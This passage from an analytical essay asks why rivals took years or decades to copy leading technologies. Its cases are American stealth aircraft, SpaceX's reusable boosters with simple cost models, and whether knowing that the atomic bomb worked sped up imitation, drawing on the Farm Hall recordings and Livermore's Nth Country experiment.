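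But secrecy did not protect the lead for long. In August 1980, before the F-117 had flown, the US defense secretary announced that the United States had found a way to make aircraft much harder for radar to detect. The 1991 Gulf War then showed that the technology worked. F-117s made up 2.5% of the attacking force on the first day but struck 31% of the targets, according to Brow. Russia's prototype flew 19 years after that war, so secrecy can explain only the early part of the delay.

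The Soviet collapse delayed Russia by roughly another decade. The aircraft maker MiG began a new fighter in the 1980s, did not fly a prototype until 2000 and never put it into production. Work on the Su-57 started in 2002. But the Soviet Union was probably not close to a stealth aircraft before it collapsed. American intelligence judged in the 1980s that any Soviet programme was in its early stages and probably would not put an aircraft into service until the 1990s. The collapse also does not explain China's delay, since China's economy grew quickly throughout the 1990s.

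Stealth aircraft are expensive even for the United States, which built only 21 B-2s and stopped making the F-22 in 2011 after fewer than 200. Brow tries to measure what countries could afford with an index of each country's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel. In 2007 Russia scored 0.03, the United States 0.14, and China 0.19. But the Soviet Union scored higher than the United States throughout the 1980s, when only the United States had stealth aircraft in service. The index leaves out electronics and software, which the F-117 needed to fly.

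Congress banned exports of the F-22 in the 1990s, so no rival could buy one the way the Soviet Union had bought British jet engines. American allies had little reason to build their own stealth aircraft. The United States sold the later F-35 to allies, and Israel declared its first squadron operational in December 2017, months after China commissioned the J-20.

### Air defences instead of copies

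The Soviet Union had good reason to spend its money on air defence instead of stealth aircraft. It expected American bombers to attack its territory, and Soviet-made missiles had already done well against American aircraft over Vietnam and Israeli aircraft in the 1973 war. A country that mainly wants to defend its own airspace gains more from radars and missiles than from stealth aircraft. Brow concludes that the Soviet Union had the scientists and factories to build stealth aircraft but chose air defence. In 1987 the US defense secretary claimed that American bombers had forced Moscow to spend the equivalent of more than $120 billion on air defence, but he was defending his own bomber budget, so the figure needs some caution.

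Stealth appealed to the Pentagon partly because it made Soviet investment in air defence less useful. The Soviet Union could not easily change course, because it had based its doctrine on air defence for decades.

China made a similar choice at first, but began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, when its aircraft industry had experience only with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Choice can therefore explain why no rival started for so long, but not why China took two decades after it started.

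### Has complexity made weapons harder to copy?

Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons have become so complex that imitating them no longer saves much time or money. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-22 uses 1.7 million and the F-35 uses 5.6 million. Because the parts must work together, the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

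This complexity means that a follower needs more absorptive capacity, and more specialised capacity. Rolls-Royce was a carmaker when it began making aircraft engines in the First World War, and it was delivering a reliable one within a year. A carmaker could not move into stealth aircraft in the same way today, because the work needs special test ranges, wind tunnels and people with years of experience on similar aircraft. Small errors also matter more. Three screws protruding less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low radar signature.

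The knowledge has also become more tacit and spread across more people. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a spy or defector could supply only a small part of what a rival needs. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. In 2017, six years after F-22 production ended, the US Air Force found that restarting it would cost about $10 billion, not including the aircraft themselves.

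Their main evidence is a comparison between China's attempt to match the American F-22 and Imperial Germany's attempt to match HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. Germany had little more than a decade of experience with large warships, and its navy had neglected turbines and long-range gunnery, yet it matched the *Dreadnought* in three to five years. China had far faster economic growth, foreign investment and stolen American data, but twenty years after the J-20 project began, the plane was still inferior to the F-22 in its engines, software and radar signature from the side and rear. The F-22 had also taken about twenty years to go from the start of the project to service, so China saved no time by following.

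Japan's battleships and fighter aircraft offer a second comparison. In 1905 Japan bought most of its warships from Britain, but by 1913 it had built battleships that were faster and heavier than British ones. In the 1980s and 1990s, when it was a world leader in electronics, it based its F-2 fighter on the American F-16 and built it with American help. The F-2 was no better than the F-16 and cost at least twice as much.

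The dreadnought comparison exaggerates the difference, because it counts Germany's time from the appearance of the British ship but China's from the start of its own programme. Germany's first dreadnought entered service just under three years after Britain's, and the J-20 entered service twelve years after the F-22, which is still about four times as long. Gilli and Gilli also put the J-20's price at $100–120 million and the F-22's at $143 million, and calculate a saving of 14 to 20%. Those prices give a saving of 16 to 30%, which is a larger reward for imitation.

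The political scientist Robert Farley accepts in The Diplomat that complexity probably slowed the spread of stealth, but he thinks the *Dreadnought* is a poor comparison. The ship combined existing technologies in a new way, and Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun battleship first but built theirs more slowly. Farley considers precision-guided weapons a closer modern equivalent to the *Dreadnought* because they also combine existing parts, and China seems to have mastered them better than stealth. He adds that missiles and even nuclear weapons spread mainly when countries choose to spend money on them. If he is right, complexity explains why rivals took so long to field stealth aircraft, but that doesn't mean long lags are normal.

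A determined country can catch up, but it may take decades. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli answered the common objection that determination is enough by noting that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and its best one still exploded in ground tests. China has since put that engine into service, after about three decades of work.

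### What China could steal

Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, according to Gilli and Gilli. China also obtained wreckage of an F-117 that Serbia shot down in 1999. In 2010 an American court convicted Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2, of selling stealth technology to China.

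The dates limit how much the hacking can have contributed to the first J-20, which flew in January 2011. Its designers must have settled its basic shape before the last of these thefts and probably before the one in 2009. Unlike the F-22, the J-20 has small wings in front of its main ones, which make it easier to detect from the front. Gilli and Gilli suggest that China needed them because its flight-control software was weaker. Stolen data may have helped more with later versions and with electronics.

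Stolen designs also leave a lot out. Mauro Gilli told Gady that they may be out of date, contain instructions outsiders can't understand, or omit how to make a material. Even a perfect part can corrode because of the metal next to it.

### Stealth aircraft in 2026

China has closed much of the gap since Gilli and Gilli published their article in 2019. Outside estimates put its J-20 fleet at more than 200 by 2025. China showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024, and a month later people photographed two new tailless aircraft over Chinese cities. The National Interest's *China’s New Sixth-Generation Fighter Jet Matters* rated Chinese aircraft electronics as comparable to those of the F-22 and F-35, though still behind them, and gave 2035 as the supposed date for China's next generation of fighters.

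Russia has at most a few dozen Su-57s. The United States and its allies have more than a thousand F-35s, and a new American bomber, the B-21, has been flying since November 2023. The American lead over China in stealth fighters now rests on numbers, experience and quality that outsiders can't measure well. No rival has a stealth bomber in service yet.

### Did the lead end in 2002?

In a comparison of three twentieth-century technological leads, Brow argues that the American stealth advantage ended in 2002 because Russia and China had found ways to counter it. A rival first fielded a stealth aircraft fifteen years later.

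| Case | Leader | Length according to Brow | What ended the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radar | Britain | About nine months in 1940 | Germany organised its own radars into an effective warning system |
| Atomic weapons | United States | Under five years, 1945–1949 | The first Soviet test |
| Stealth | United States | Nearly twenty years, mid-1980s to 2002 | Russian and Chinese countermeasures |

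The radar case is unusual because the country with the lead had the worse equipment. German radars of the late 1930s were more accurate and easier to move than Britain's Chain Home stations. But Britain had a clear use for radar, stopping German bombers, and connected its stations to a central command that told fighters when and where to take off, so pilots did not have to patrol around the clock. Germany had no such system, and its officers misjudged Britain's. In 1939 Germany sent an airship to listen for British radar, but its receivers were tuned to the short wavelengths that German sets used. The nine months are a loose estimate, since historians usually date the Battle of Britain from July to October 1940.

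Brow's end date for stealth, 2002, is also weak. He takes it from the year in which an American think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, published its first papers on "anti-access" strategies, which use long-range missiles and layered air defences to keep American forces out of a region. These strategies can neutralise a stealth aircraft without detecting it, by threatening the airfields it needs. But American analysts began to publish on them before a rival had made them work. Russia's S-400 air defence system entered service in 2007, and China's first ballistic missile for attacking aircraft carriers followed around 2010. Using those dates would make the lead about five to eight years longer, and even they are right only if the weapons work against stealth aircraft as intended.

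Combat has not settled the question. Serbia shot down an F-117 with an old Soviet missile, but the aircraft had been flying the same routes for days, and Brow rightly does not treat the loss as the end of the lead. The United States stopped flying U-2s over the Soviet Union after losing one in 1960, but it used F-117s again over Iraq in 2003. In June 2025 American B-2s bombed Iranian nuclear sites and returned safely, although Israel had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, says American military technology gave the United States a decisive advantage over regional opponents for more than two decades after the Cold War. This is consistent with Brow's account, because his date applies only to Russia and China. The United States has never sent stealth aircraft against either country's defences in a war, so nobody outside the armed forces involved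 can say with much confidence how well the aircraft would do.

Brow also measures each lead differently. He ends the atomic lead when a rival first tests the same weapon, but ends the stealth lead when rivals have a countermeasure. If he had measured stealth the way he measured the bomb, the lead would have lasted until Russia first flew a stealth aircraft in 2010. If he had compared the quality of the equipment in the radar case, Britain would have had no lead at all.

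This weakens his conclusion that a lead depends most on how well a country builds the technology into its strategy and on international instability, and less on industry or secrecy. Stealth was the longest lead he studied, and the main rival it was designed to beat no longer existed for most of the 1990s.

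## Why did reusable orbital rockets stay with one company for a decade?

The American company SpaceX landed the first stage of its Falcon 9 rocket at Cape Canaveral on 21 December 2015. Nobody else landed a stage of an orbital rocket until almost ten years later, when Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin did it with its New Glenn on 13 November 2025. Most rivals took so long because they started late. They doubted that reuse would save money, and the largest had just committed to new rockets that could not land. Secrecy can't explain the delay, because SpaceX broadcast the landing live.

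### What SpaceX did first

An orbital rocket has at least two stages. The first, called the booster, lifts the rocket through the thick part of the atmosphere and drops away after two or three minutes. A smaller upper stage then carries the payload into orbit. Most boosters used to fall into the sea or onto empty land. The Falcon 9 booster turns around, restarts some of its nine engines to slow down, steers with small fins, and then restarts an engine to land upright on legs.

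Blue Origin had landed its New Shepard rocket four weeks earlier. Weitering, in *On this day in space! Nov. 23, 2015*, calls this the first successful vertical landing from space. But New Shepard is suborbital. It carries a capsule almost straight up to about 100 kilometres and lets it fall back, which takes less than a fifth of the speed a satellite needs to stay in orbit. The Falcon 9 booster doesn't reach orbital speed either, but it has to push a heavy upper stage towards that speed, so it returns faster and from further away. If any vertical landing from space counts as the milestone, Blue Origin was first and its lead lasted 28 days.

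SpaceX launched a used booster for the first time on 30 March 2017. It claims in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, that the 2015 landing gave it "at least a 10-year lead over the industry". Blue Origin's New Glenn booster landed slightly less than ten years after SpaceX's, so the claim is not quite true of landings. SpaceX still leads by a wide margin in the number of flights on used boosters.

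### Who has landed and who has flown again

| Rocket | First booster recovery | Time after Falcon 9 | Flights on used boosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 (SpaceX) | December 2015 | | Since March 2017, and 157 of 165 launches in 2025 |
| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | November 2025 | 9 years 11 months | First one by May 2026 |
| Long March 10B (Chinese state) | July 2026 | 10½ years | None by late November 2026 |
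| Zhuque-3 (LandSpace, China) | August 2026 | 10 years 8 months | None by late November 2026 |

New Glenn's booster landed on its second attempt, by which time SpaceX had made 532 successful landings (Wicho, *Blue Origin consigue recuperar la primera etapa de su cohete New Glenn*, 2025). Blue Origin has since reflown a New Glenn booster, about nine years after SpaceX first reflew one of its own. On 28 May 2026 another New Glenn exploded during a ground engine test and damaged the rocket's only working launch pad (Tech Times, *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026*, 2026). Five months later Blue Origin had rebuilt the pad's tower and still hoped to fly by the end of the year (FOX 35 Orlando, *Blue Origin rebuilds tower at Cape Canaveral Space Force Base*, 2026).

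China first tried to recover orbital boosters in December 2025, with Zhuque-3 and the state-built Long March 12A. Both rockets put their upper stages into orbit but lost their boosters. Scripps News' *China advances reusable rocket program with successful booster recovery* (2026) mentions several failures in the months before the first success. The first success came on 10 July 2026, when a Long March 10B on its maiden flight dropped its booster into a net on a platform at sea (张, 2026, *Nation nails reusable rocket landing in stunning sea catch*). China planned to fly the booster again by the end of the year (Wall, 2026, *Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch for 1st time*). A Zhuque-3 booster landed on legs in the north-western province of Gansu on 19 August. By then Chinese engineers had known for more than ten years that a booster could land, but the Long March team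 used a method SpaceX had never tried.

Others are copying SpaceX more directly. In October 2024, SpaceX caught the booster of its much larger Starship rocket with two mechanical arms on the launch tower. A Shenzhen company founded in February 2024 has tested a similar tower on the ground and wants to fly its own rocket in 2027, according to *中國版｢筷子夾｣回收火箭 深圳企業完成國內首個回收塔架地面試驗* (鄭, 2026).

Rocket Lab, an American company that launches small satellites, announced its reusable Neutron rocket in 2021 and aimed to fly it in 2024, but the first flight is now due in 2027. Europe is further behind. In 2025 the manufacturer ArianeGroup set up Themis, a test stage with one engine, at a site in northern Sweden to prepare for low hops. SpaceX began flying hops like these in 2012.

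### How many flights before reuse pays?

The landing videos showed that a booster could come back but not what it cost to fly it again, and SpaceX was a private company that did not publish its accounts. The only precedent, NASA's Space Shuttle, was discouraging because it needed so much work between flights that it was never cheap.

In 2020 Tory Bruno, head of the American launch company United Launch Alliance (ULA), estimated that reuse would pay only if boosters averaged about ten flights each across the fleet. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, replied that year that reuse broke even at about two flights and was clearly ahead at three. He put the payload lost to reuse at under 40% and the cost of recovery and refurbishment at under 10%.

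A simple model shows how both could be reasonable. Suppose a rocket that flies once costs 100 units. LandSpace puts the first stage of Zhuque-3 at about 70% of the build cost, according to Global Times' *All 9 recovered engines from China’s Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*, so let the booster cost 70 and everything else 30. Fuel hardly matters, at 1 to 3% of launch expenses. If recovering and refurbishing the booster costs 10 each time it flies again, and it makes *n* flights in all, then

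cost per flight = 30 + 70/*n* + 10(*n* − 1)/*n* = 40 + 60/*n*.

The booster also has to carry legs and keep some fuel for landing, so the rocket lifts less. Falcon 9 can put about 23 tonnes into low orbit if SpaceX discards the booster and about 17.5 tonnes if the booster lands on a ship, a loss of roughly a quarter. Comparing costs per tonne therefore means dividing the cost per flight by the share of the payload that remains. The last column uses more pessimistic assumptions, with refurbishment at 25 units and a payload loss of 40%.

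| Flights per booster | Cost per flight (refurbishment 10) | Cost per unit of payload (refurbishment 10, payload loss 25%) | Cost per unit of payload (refurbishment 25, payload loss 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 133 | 167 |
| 2 | 70 | 93 | 129 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 117 |
| 5 | 52 | 69 | 107 |
| 10 | 46 | 61 | 99 |
| 34 | 42 | 56 | 94 |

A rocket that flies once costs 100 per unit of payload, so reuse pays from the second flight under the first set of assumptions, but only after the ninth under the more pessimistic set. If refurbishment cost 30 and the payload loss was 40%, reuse would never pay, however often the booster flew. Whether reuse saved money therefore depended heavily on the cost of refurbishment, which no outsider knew and SpaceX could learn only by refurbishing boosters.

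Outsiders still don't know SpaceX's launch costs for certain. The newsletter longyield, in *spacex files for the largest ipo*, puts refurbishment at about $250,000 per booster and the marginal cost of a launch at under $28 million, but gives no source. The analysts Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor (2026), in *SpaceX IPO*, conclude that even the company's filing leaves its launch costs and long-term economics unresolved.

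A Falcon 9 booster first made a tenth flight in May 2021, more than five years after the first landing. Bruno's test was stricter, since it required an average of ten flights per booster. A sceptic who waited for even one booster to reach ten flights had much less time to respond than the ten-year lag suggests.

Rivals were under little price pressure to develop reusable rockets quickly. SpaceX's filing cites NASA's estimate that the first Falcon 9 cut the cost of reaching orbit by about 85% from its historical average, to $2,700 a kilogram, in 2010, five years before the first landing. SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 launch for $62 million in 2016 and charges $74 million now, so it seems to have kept most of what it saved through reuse.

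### Rockets that could not land

In December 2014, a year before SpaceX's first landing, European governments agreed to develop Ariane 6. ULA announced its Vulcan rocket in April 2015. Both rockets first flew in 2024. Their designers made the main choices before any Falcon 9 had landed, and those choices ruled out landing.

The main difficulty is the engines. A booster that has burned nearly all its fuel is light, and a single large engine would push it back up even at low power. Falcon 9 can land on one of its nine small engines, but even at its lowest setting that engine pushes harder than the empty booster weighs. The booster therefore can't hover, and the engine has to bring its speed to zero just as it reaches the ground. Ariane 6 has one main engine, which cannot restart in flight, and solid-fuel boosters, which cannot shut down once lit. Vulcan has two large engines, and ULA planned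 to recover only those, by parachute. Landing either rocket upright would have required a new design.

Blue Origin announced New Glenn in 2016 but did not fly it until January 2025, and it landed a booster ten months later. Most of its lag behind SpaceX was therefore the time it took to build an orbital rocket at all. SpaceX had been flying Falcon 9 since 2010 and landed a booster in 2015, on the rocket's twentieth flight.

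LandSpace is the better measure of how long it takes to copy booster landing. It flew its first low test hop in January 2024 and landed a Zhuque-3 booster 31 months later. SpaceX took 39 months from its first hop to its first landing, so LandSpace needed only about a fifth less time, despite ten years of public footage.

### Why a busy launcher gains more

Alain Charmeau, then head of ArianeGroup, gave a different argument against reuse in 2018. He said that if Europe launched ten rockets a year and each booster flew ten times, his factory would build one booster and then have no work for the rest of the year. The argument is partly about jobs, which are one reason European governments pay for Ariane. It also leaves out the upper stages, ten of which the factory would still need to build each year. SpaceX used only eight new Falcon boosters in 2025 but needed a new upper stage for every launch.

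But Charmeau was right that the number of launches matters. Musk has put the cost of developing reuse at about $1 billion. Suppose a launch on a new rocket costs $50 million, boosters fly ten times, and the satellites are light enough that the lost payload doesn't matter. In the model above, with refurbishment at 10 units, reuse saves 54%, or $27 million a launch, and recovers the $1 billion after 37 launches. That would take almost four years for a company with ten launches a year, but only twelve weeks for SpaceX at its 2025 rate. Rivals could have been right that reuse was a poor investment for them, even though it was an excellent one for SpaceX.

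SpaceX created most of its own demand. It began launching Starlink, its network of internet satellites, in 2019.

| Falcon launches | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For customers | 33 | 45 | 43 |
| For SpaceX itself | 63 | 89 | 122 |
| Total | 96 | 134 | 165 |

Almost three-quarters of SpaceX's launches in 2025 carried its own satellites. With only outside customers, the payback in the example would take about ten months. A rival without its own satellite network had to win launches from outside customers, and SpaceX was already competing for them.

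Amazon's competing satellite network reduced the pressure on older launch companies to develop reusable rockets. In 2022 Amazon ordered up to 83 launches from ULA, Arianespace and Blue Origin, which filled the order books of ULA and Arianespace even though their boosters could not land. China's planned satellite networks, with thousands of satellites each, help explain why its companies began serious work on reuse.

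### Learning by flying

Frequent launches also make it cheaper to experiment. SpaceX practised landing boosters on flights that customers had already paid for. It would otherwise have thrown the boosters away, so a crash cost it little beyond the damage to the landing ship. Two boosters crashed on ships in January and April 2015 before one landed in December. A company that launches twice a year can make only two such attempts in that time.

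Refurbishment also improves with flight data. LandSpace took apart all nine engines from its first recovered booster, checked them and ran them again on a test stand. Jiao Yamin, who heads planning at the engine factory, told Global Times that the hardest decision was how much to inspect, and that only real flight data could show which parts engineers did not need to open. LandSpace had data from one recovered booster, while SpaceX by March 2026 had made more than 540 launches with used boosters and had flown one of them about 34 times.

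According to the table, though, long-lived boosters give SpaceX little protection from rivals. Flying a booster ten times already brings most of the savings, and going on to 34 flights lowers the cost per flight only from 46 to 42. A rival that reached ten flights per booster would be close to SpaceX on this measure, but it would still have to spread the cost of its factory, launch pads and engineers over far fewer launches.

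Accidents also set back small launch companies more than large ones. In September 2016, SpaceX lost a Falcon 9 and damaged a launch pad in a similar explosion before an engine test, but it resumed flights four and a half months later from its other pad, in California. Blue Origin had no second pad to use in 2026. At its 2025 rate, SpaceX would have launched about 69 Falcons in the five months Blue Origin spent rebuilding the tower.

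### The end of Falcon 9

SpaceX plans to retire Falcon 9 in about 2028 and move its launches to Starship, which it designed so that both stages could be recovered. According to the company's filing, it has caught and reused Starship's booster, but by June 2026 it had not caught the upper stage. After thirteen flights, Starship had not put a payload into a stable orbit, according to the blog Live in the Future.

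Satellite analyst Tim Farrar, quoted in *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026), warned that without full reuse a Starship launch might cost as much as $100 million, or $1,000 a kilogram with a full load of 100 tonnes. If longyield's figure of $28 million a launch is right, Falcon 9 costs SpaceX about $1,600 a kilogram with a full load and a booster landing at sea. Starship would then be cheaper per kilogram, but the saving would be much smaller than the 99% cut from the historical average that SpaceX is aiming for.

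Rivals may therefore match Falcon 9 only as SpaceX stops flying it. They could still do well, since SpaceX intends to use the early Starships mainly for its own satellites and customers expect a shortage of launches. ETV Bharat's *Cheaper, Better, Further* (2026) reported that Blue Origin is developing a booster engine that it claims will give more thrust at a quarter of the cost. Rocket Lab has sold 16 launches on Neutron before its first flight and has no openings until the 2030s. It has raised the price from $55 million to $70 million, $4 million less than SpaceX charges for a Falcon 9, according to Space.com's *'There's tremendous demand'* (2026). Neutron will lift 13 tonnes, about three-quarters of what Falcon 9 carries when its booster lands on a ship.

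## Does knowing that something is possible make it quicker to repeat?

Rivals took about ten years to repeat SpaceX's booster landing, even though they could watch it live. In 1945, by contrast, many American scientists thought the main secret of the atomic bomb was that it worked, and that Hiroshima had given it away. A successful test shows everyone who hears about it that the technology is possible. It usually reveals much less about which route works, and almost none of the tacit skill that engineers need to follow that route.

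### Five routes, one of which works

Suppose there are five ways to build something, each takes two years to try, and exactly one works. A follower that tries them in turn is equally likely to succeed on any of the five attempts, so it needs 2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/5 = 6 years on average. A follower that knows which one works needs two years. Knowing only that one of the five works does not shorten the search, because the follower still doesn't know which to try first. But that knowledge can justify paying to try all five at once, which also takes two years.

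| What the follower knows | How it searches | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the five routes works | One after another | 6 years | 3 routes |
| One of the five routes works | All five at once | 2 years | 5 routes |
| Which route works | That route only | 2 years | 1 route |

Suppose each route costs $1 billion to try and the technology is worth $10 billion to a government. Before anyone has demonstrated it, the government thinks there is a 30% chance that one of the five routes will work. Trying them all would cost $5 billion for an average return of $3 billion. Trying them one at a time isn't worthwhile either, because each attempt costs $1 billion and has only a 6 to 8% chance of succeeding, so the government doesn't try any of them.

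After a rival demonstrates the technology, the government knows that one of the five routes works, so the search is worth paying for. Trying all five at once would bring the technology four years sooner for an extra $2 billion, which a government that feels threatened may well think worthwhile.

### Was the bomb's main secret that it worked?

Ord calls the fact that a bomb was feasible "a single bit of information". That information was valuable because governments could not tell how much a bomb would cost, or whether it would take years or decades. In 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that nobody could build one without turning the United States into a huge factory. Two years later Britain's MAUD committee put the cost of a uranium plant at $20 million, but the American plants eventually cost more than 40 times as much.

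Ord compares the decision to fund a bomb project to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder wins. A government that spends too little gets no bomb and loses the money. After Hiroshima, governments knew that enough money and labour would produce a bomb, and news reports gave them a rough idea of how much.

The Americans had started without knowing that an atomic bomb was possible. They worked on uranium and plutonium bombs at the same time, tried several ways of enriching uranium, and dropped one bomb of each kind within three days. Some scientists on the project argued against using the bomb, even in a test. If it was never used, other countries might assume that the project had failed and not try to build a bomb themselves, according to The University of Chicago Magazine.

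The Soviet Union greatly expanded its bomb project after Hiroshima, as we would expect if knowing that a bomb is possible makes it quicker to build one. But it is a poor test of that claim, because its spies had already supplied much of the knowledge of how to build one. Other countries got some of that knowledge six days after Hiroshima, when the American government published the Smyth Report. American scientists quoted in Time's *Heads Up* thought that trained staff could follow any of the routes to a bomb described in the report, and that other countries could have bombs in two to five years. Bethe and Seitz thought their five-year forecast held for almost any industrial nation, and Time's *World War III Preview* summed up their view as "there is no essential secret."

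The government left some of the method out of the report, but it drew attention to one detail by removing it. The first version mentioned a problem that could affect reactors, and the second did not. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and realised that the problem was important.

Britain, France and China knew from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible, but they took 7 to 19 years to test their own. Knowing that a technology is possible helps only a government that wants it and can pay for it.

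### The German physicists at Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. Most of them had worked on Germany's uranium project. In June 1942 the project's researchers had told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had, according to *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* from GHDI, an online archive of German history. The Germans took that estimate as a reason to stop. The United States, with far more people and money, tested a bomb 37 months after the Germans gave their estimate.

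On the evening of 6 August a British officer told Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, about Hiroshima, and Hahn told the others at dinner. Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist among them, said he didn't believe a word of it. He suggested that some amateur had bluffed the Americans, and later that the bomb was a chemical explosive. Hahn said he had not expected an atomic bomb for another twenty years. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had not yet accepted the news, said that "if it's easy and the Allies know it's easy," then the Allies also knew that the Germans would soon work out how to do it.

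The German scientists heard the official announcement on the radio at nine o'clock. Heisenberg mentioned that 180,000 people had worked on the bomb, and the chemist Paul Harteck said that was a hundred times more than Germany had had. Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. Erich Bagge admired the Americans for risking so many millions. If Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, he said, all the physicists would have had their heads cut off. An all-pay auction carries a similar risk, because the losers must also pay what they bid.

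Heisenberg also corrected his physics. That night he gave Hahn a badly wrong estimate of how much material a bomb would need, and admitted that he had never worked it out because he had not believed anyone could produce the material in pure form. By 14 August he was giving the others a broadly correct lecture on the subject, according to Jeremy Bernstein's 1992 article in The New York Review of Books. He had spent the eight days in between in detention, with newspapers and a radio. Two refugee physicists in Britain had made a similar calculation in 1940, and their result helped persuade the British and then the Americans to pursue a bomb. Heisenberg had seen little reason to do the calculation until he knew that a bomb worked.

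Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, find no convincing evidence that Heisenberg had done the calculation earlier. They also describe how the internees began to say that they had never wanted to build a bomb, a story that one of them, Max von Laue, later traced to conversations at the dinner table. Bernstein and Cassidy reject this story and say the Germans had convinced themselves that a bomb was unworkable in wartime. Klaus Gottstein, a Munich physicist, is more sympathetic to Heisenberg and says he was relieved to be spared the moral choice. But Gottstein also says Heisenberg thought a bomb was possible in principle and too costly to finish during the war. Both accounts suggest that the Germans doubted they could build a bomb during the war more than they doubted that one was possible.

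The news led Heisenberg to correct his calculation in about a week, but Germany could not have built a bomb that quickly. German scientists had never got a reactor to run, and Bagge said that nobody in the country had separated uranium. Two of the internees, von Weizsäcker and Karl Wirtz, agreed that the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build a bomb, but it took four.

Earlier hints had not convinced them. Hahn had noticed that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940, which suggested that the Allies were working on it in secret. But a rival's attempt is much weaker evidence of feasibility than its success.

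### Three physicists and a library

In May 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified sources, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The "Nth country" was whichever nation might get the bomb next.

The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three, with the physicists working part-time for a total of about three person-years.

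A committee of laboratory staff supervised the physicists and communicated with them only in writing, so that facial expressions could not give anything away. In April 1967 the physicists staged a hypothetical test of their design. They then briefed officials around the country, and did not learn whether the design would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as Hiroshima, according to the National Security Archive.

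The experiment is good evidence that by the 1960s a country did not need spies to design a first atomic bomb. It is weaker evidence that knowing a bomb is possible helps much on its own. The physicists said they had an advantage over the wartime designers because they knew a bomb could be built and had a large published literature to consult. They also reported possible security leaks, both in that literature and at the laboratory. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

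The three physicists also did only the cheapest part of the work, the design. The laboratory estimated that a country's plants to make the bomb material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. The Soviet project copied an American design and still had to build an industry. The physicists judged that they could not design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it, although such bombs had been known to work for more than a decade.

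### Discoveries that nobody had demonstrated

Two teams sometimes reach the same result without knowing about each other, as Whittle and von Ohain apparently did with the jet engine. Such cases show how far followers can get without a demonstration that the result is possible.

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person. They argued that an invention becomes inevitable once the things it depends on exist. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. They suggested it was inevitable once there were railways and electric motors. The sociologist Robert Merton had about 260 cases by 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963),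 Merton added that enough researchers must also be paying attention to the problem.

The nuclear chain reaction fits both conditions. According to Ord, only Leo Szilard in 1933 and Lev Landau in 1934 thought of it before news of fission became public in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer then each thought of it independently within about a week, although nobody had yet produced one. But physicists had been causing fission in their laboratories since 1934 and did not recognise it for four years.

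Lists of famous cases cannot show how often independent discovery happens, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that try to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through their projects and doubles this to about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where researchers record nearly all finished protein models in a shared database, there were independent discoveries for 2.9% of proteins. The rate among American patents was only about 0.02%, based on formal disputes over who invented something first.

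If there is a 2 to 3% chance each year that someone else will make a discovery, the chance that nobody else makes it within twenty years is 54 to 67%. If the yearly chance is 10%, which Clancy uses as an illustration for important ideas, this falls to 12%. Important ideas seem to attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the biologists' database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins that several teams had worked out separately also received more citations, an average of 26 over five years compared with 17.

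Scientists who lose touch with each other also come to work on increasingly different subjects. During the First World War, citations to papers from the other side fell by 85% compared with before the war, and the subjects the two sides published on diverged more each year. Clancy also cites the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

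Many people could see that jet engines and intercontinental missiles would matter, so several countries were likely to develop them at around the same time even without a demonstration. Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to wait for decades are those whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight. Stealth aircraft, whose theory Ufimtsev was free to publish, were closer to this kind.

### Building from papers alone

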